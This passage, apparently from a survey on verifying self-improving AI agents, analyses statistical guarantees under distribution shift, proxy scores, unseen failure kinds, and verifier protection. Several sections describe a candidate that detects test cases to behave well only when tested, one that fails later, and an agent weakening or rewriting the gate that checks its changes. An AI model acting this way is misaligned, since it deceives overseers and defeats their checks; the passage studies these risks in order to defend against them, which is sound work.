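
This correction works like a larger penalty, but the test sample alone cannot determine its size. Cai and colleagues suggest sorting tasks into kinds and comparing how common each kind is in testing and in use. With 20 kinds and 10,000 tasks from each source, sampling error alone adds 7.2 points to the estimated gap at 95% confidence. A comparison of two agents has to subtract the gap once for each agent, so a 5-point improvement could not pass even if the mix of tasks were the same in testing and in use. The method also assumes that performance varies little within each kind of task.

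An update can itself change the tasks, since users may give harder work to a better coding agent, for example. Cai and colleagues can subtract this effect too, but the verifier needs a limit on it before deployment, and data collected afterward come too late to provide one.

Guarantees about rare failures are especially fragile when the mix of tasks changes. If 0.1% of tasks are of a new kind and the candidate fails all of them, its failure rate is at least 0.1%, which is 1,000 times the limit of one in a million, no matter how many trials it passed before the change.

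### Failures that the score does not count

Wu and colleagues state that their certificates cover only a specified evaluation objective. If that objective is a proxy, such as a language model's rating of an answer, the candidate may score higher on it without improving what people care about. Cai and colleagues show that if the proxy differs from the true value of every possible output by at most ε, a guaranteed gain of γ on the proxy is a true gain of at least γ − 2ε. The factor of 2 arises because the proxy score may be too high for the new agent and too low for the old one. A guaranteed 5-point gain on the proxy is therefore a true gain of at least 1 point if the proxy is accurate to within 2 points, but there may be no true gain if it is accurate only to within 3.

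Here too, a larger penalty helps if someone knows ε. But the condition has to hold for every output, including strange ones a powerful search might find. A proxy that is accurate on average can be completely wrong about some of them, which makes ε equal to 1.

A score also leaves out kinds of failure that nobody thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the chance that the next session will produce a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen. They draw tasks from the deployment distribution, run the system, and record whether each session produced a new kind of failure.

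The method resembles the betting tests for updates. To rule out a chance of u or more, a bettor wagers that no new kind of failure will appear. With a full stake, each session without one multiplies the bettor's wealth by 1 + u, while a new kind of failure takes nearly all of it. The chance of seeing a new kind can only fall as testers see more. So if it is still at least u, it was at least u at every earlier bet, and none of those bets favored the bettor. Ville's inequality therefore applies, and testers can check the result after every session. With a 5% allowed chance of error, a single bettor needs 302 sessions in a row without a new kind of failure to rule out a 1% chance.

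Early sessions usually reveal many new kinds, which would ruin a bettor who started at the beginning. Li and colleagues therefore start a new bettor in every session, each with a small share of the initial wealth. On records of real coding sessions, their bound was tighter than one based on the classical Good–Turing estimate, even when that bound had to account for only one check. They also extend the method to tasks drawn from a different but known distribution, and to cheap automated judges with occasional checks by people.

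Bounding the chance of a new kind of failure reduces dependence on a list of failures written in advance, but a reviewer still has to recognize a new failure on seeing it. The bound also doesn't account for severity, so a 1% chance of a new kind of failure could mean a 1% chance of a formatting error or of a deleted database.

### Candidates that recognize a test

A candidate that can detect test cases can behave well on them and badly elsewhere. A penalty for description length does little to prevent this. Suppose a 100-bit program gains a 20-bit condition that detects the test. With 2,000 test cases, its margin rises only from 13.4 to 14.7 percentage points, although it may fail on every case outside the test.

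If the candidate can always recognize a test, the total variation distance between test cases and real ones is 1. Subtracting that distance to account for the changed conditions leaves no guarantee, which is the correct result. More test cases of the same kind don't help. Kaur similarly points out that if a model adopts a single strategy whenever it detects a test, every further test result reflects that strategy.

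A better remedy is to take the test cases from real use and choose them after the candidate has answered. Suppose a system handles a million requests in a month, and an auditor then picks 3,000 at random and finds no failures. With 95% confidence, at most 0.1% of that month's answers were failures. The candidate could not have treated the audited requests differently, because they had not yet been chosen. But the audit covers only past answers, so it doesn't protect against a candidate that waits until later to fail. It also comes too late to prevent harm unless the system holds back risky actions until someone has checked them.

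If a candidate keeps changing itself after a test, the result covers only the version that was tested. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, call such results snapshots and argue that safety should also require "teachability", the ability to keep learning from correction after self-modification. An agent might pass every current test while becoming less responsive to feedback. Teachability is a reasonable requirement to add, but it does not avoid the statistical problem. One of their proposed checks gives the agent a batch of corrections and measures how much it changes, and an agent could recognize that test too. The simpler rule for a verifier is to treat every later self-modification as a new candidate.

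### Keeping the verifier out of reach

All of these guarantees assume that the proposer cannot alter the verifier. An agent that can rewrite the test can get any candidate accepted, whatever the penalty.

Wang and colleagues call this condition "gate integrity". An agent optimizing for higher utility may have an incentive to weaken the rule that blocks its changes, even if it has no other hostile aim. They suggest making the rule impossible to change, enforcing it from outside the agent, or requiring every change to the rule to pass a further check that preserves the same limits. The last option leads to a regress, because something must also protect the further check, and they do not claim to have solved this. If the verifier checks proofs and its replacement relies on the same theory, this option can also lead back to the Löbian obstacle. A fixed verifier that runs outside the agent's control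 avoids both problems, but people then have to make any improvements to it.
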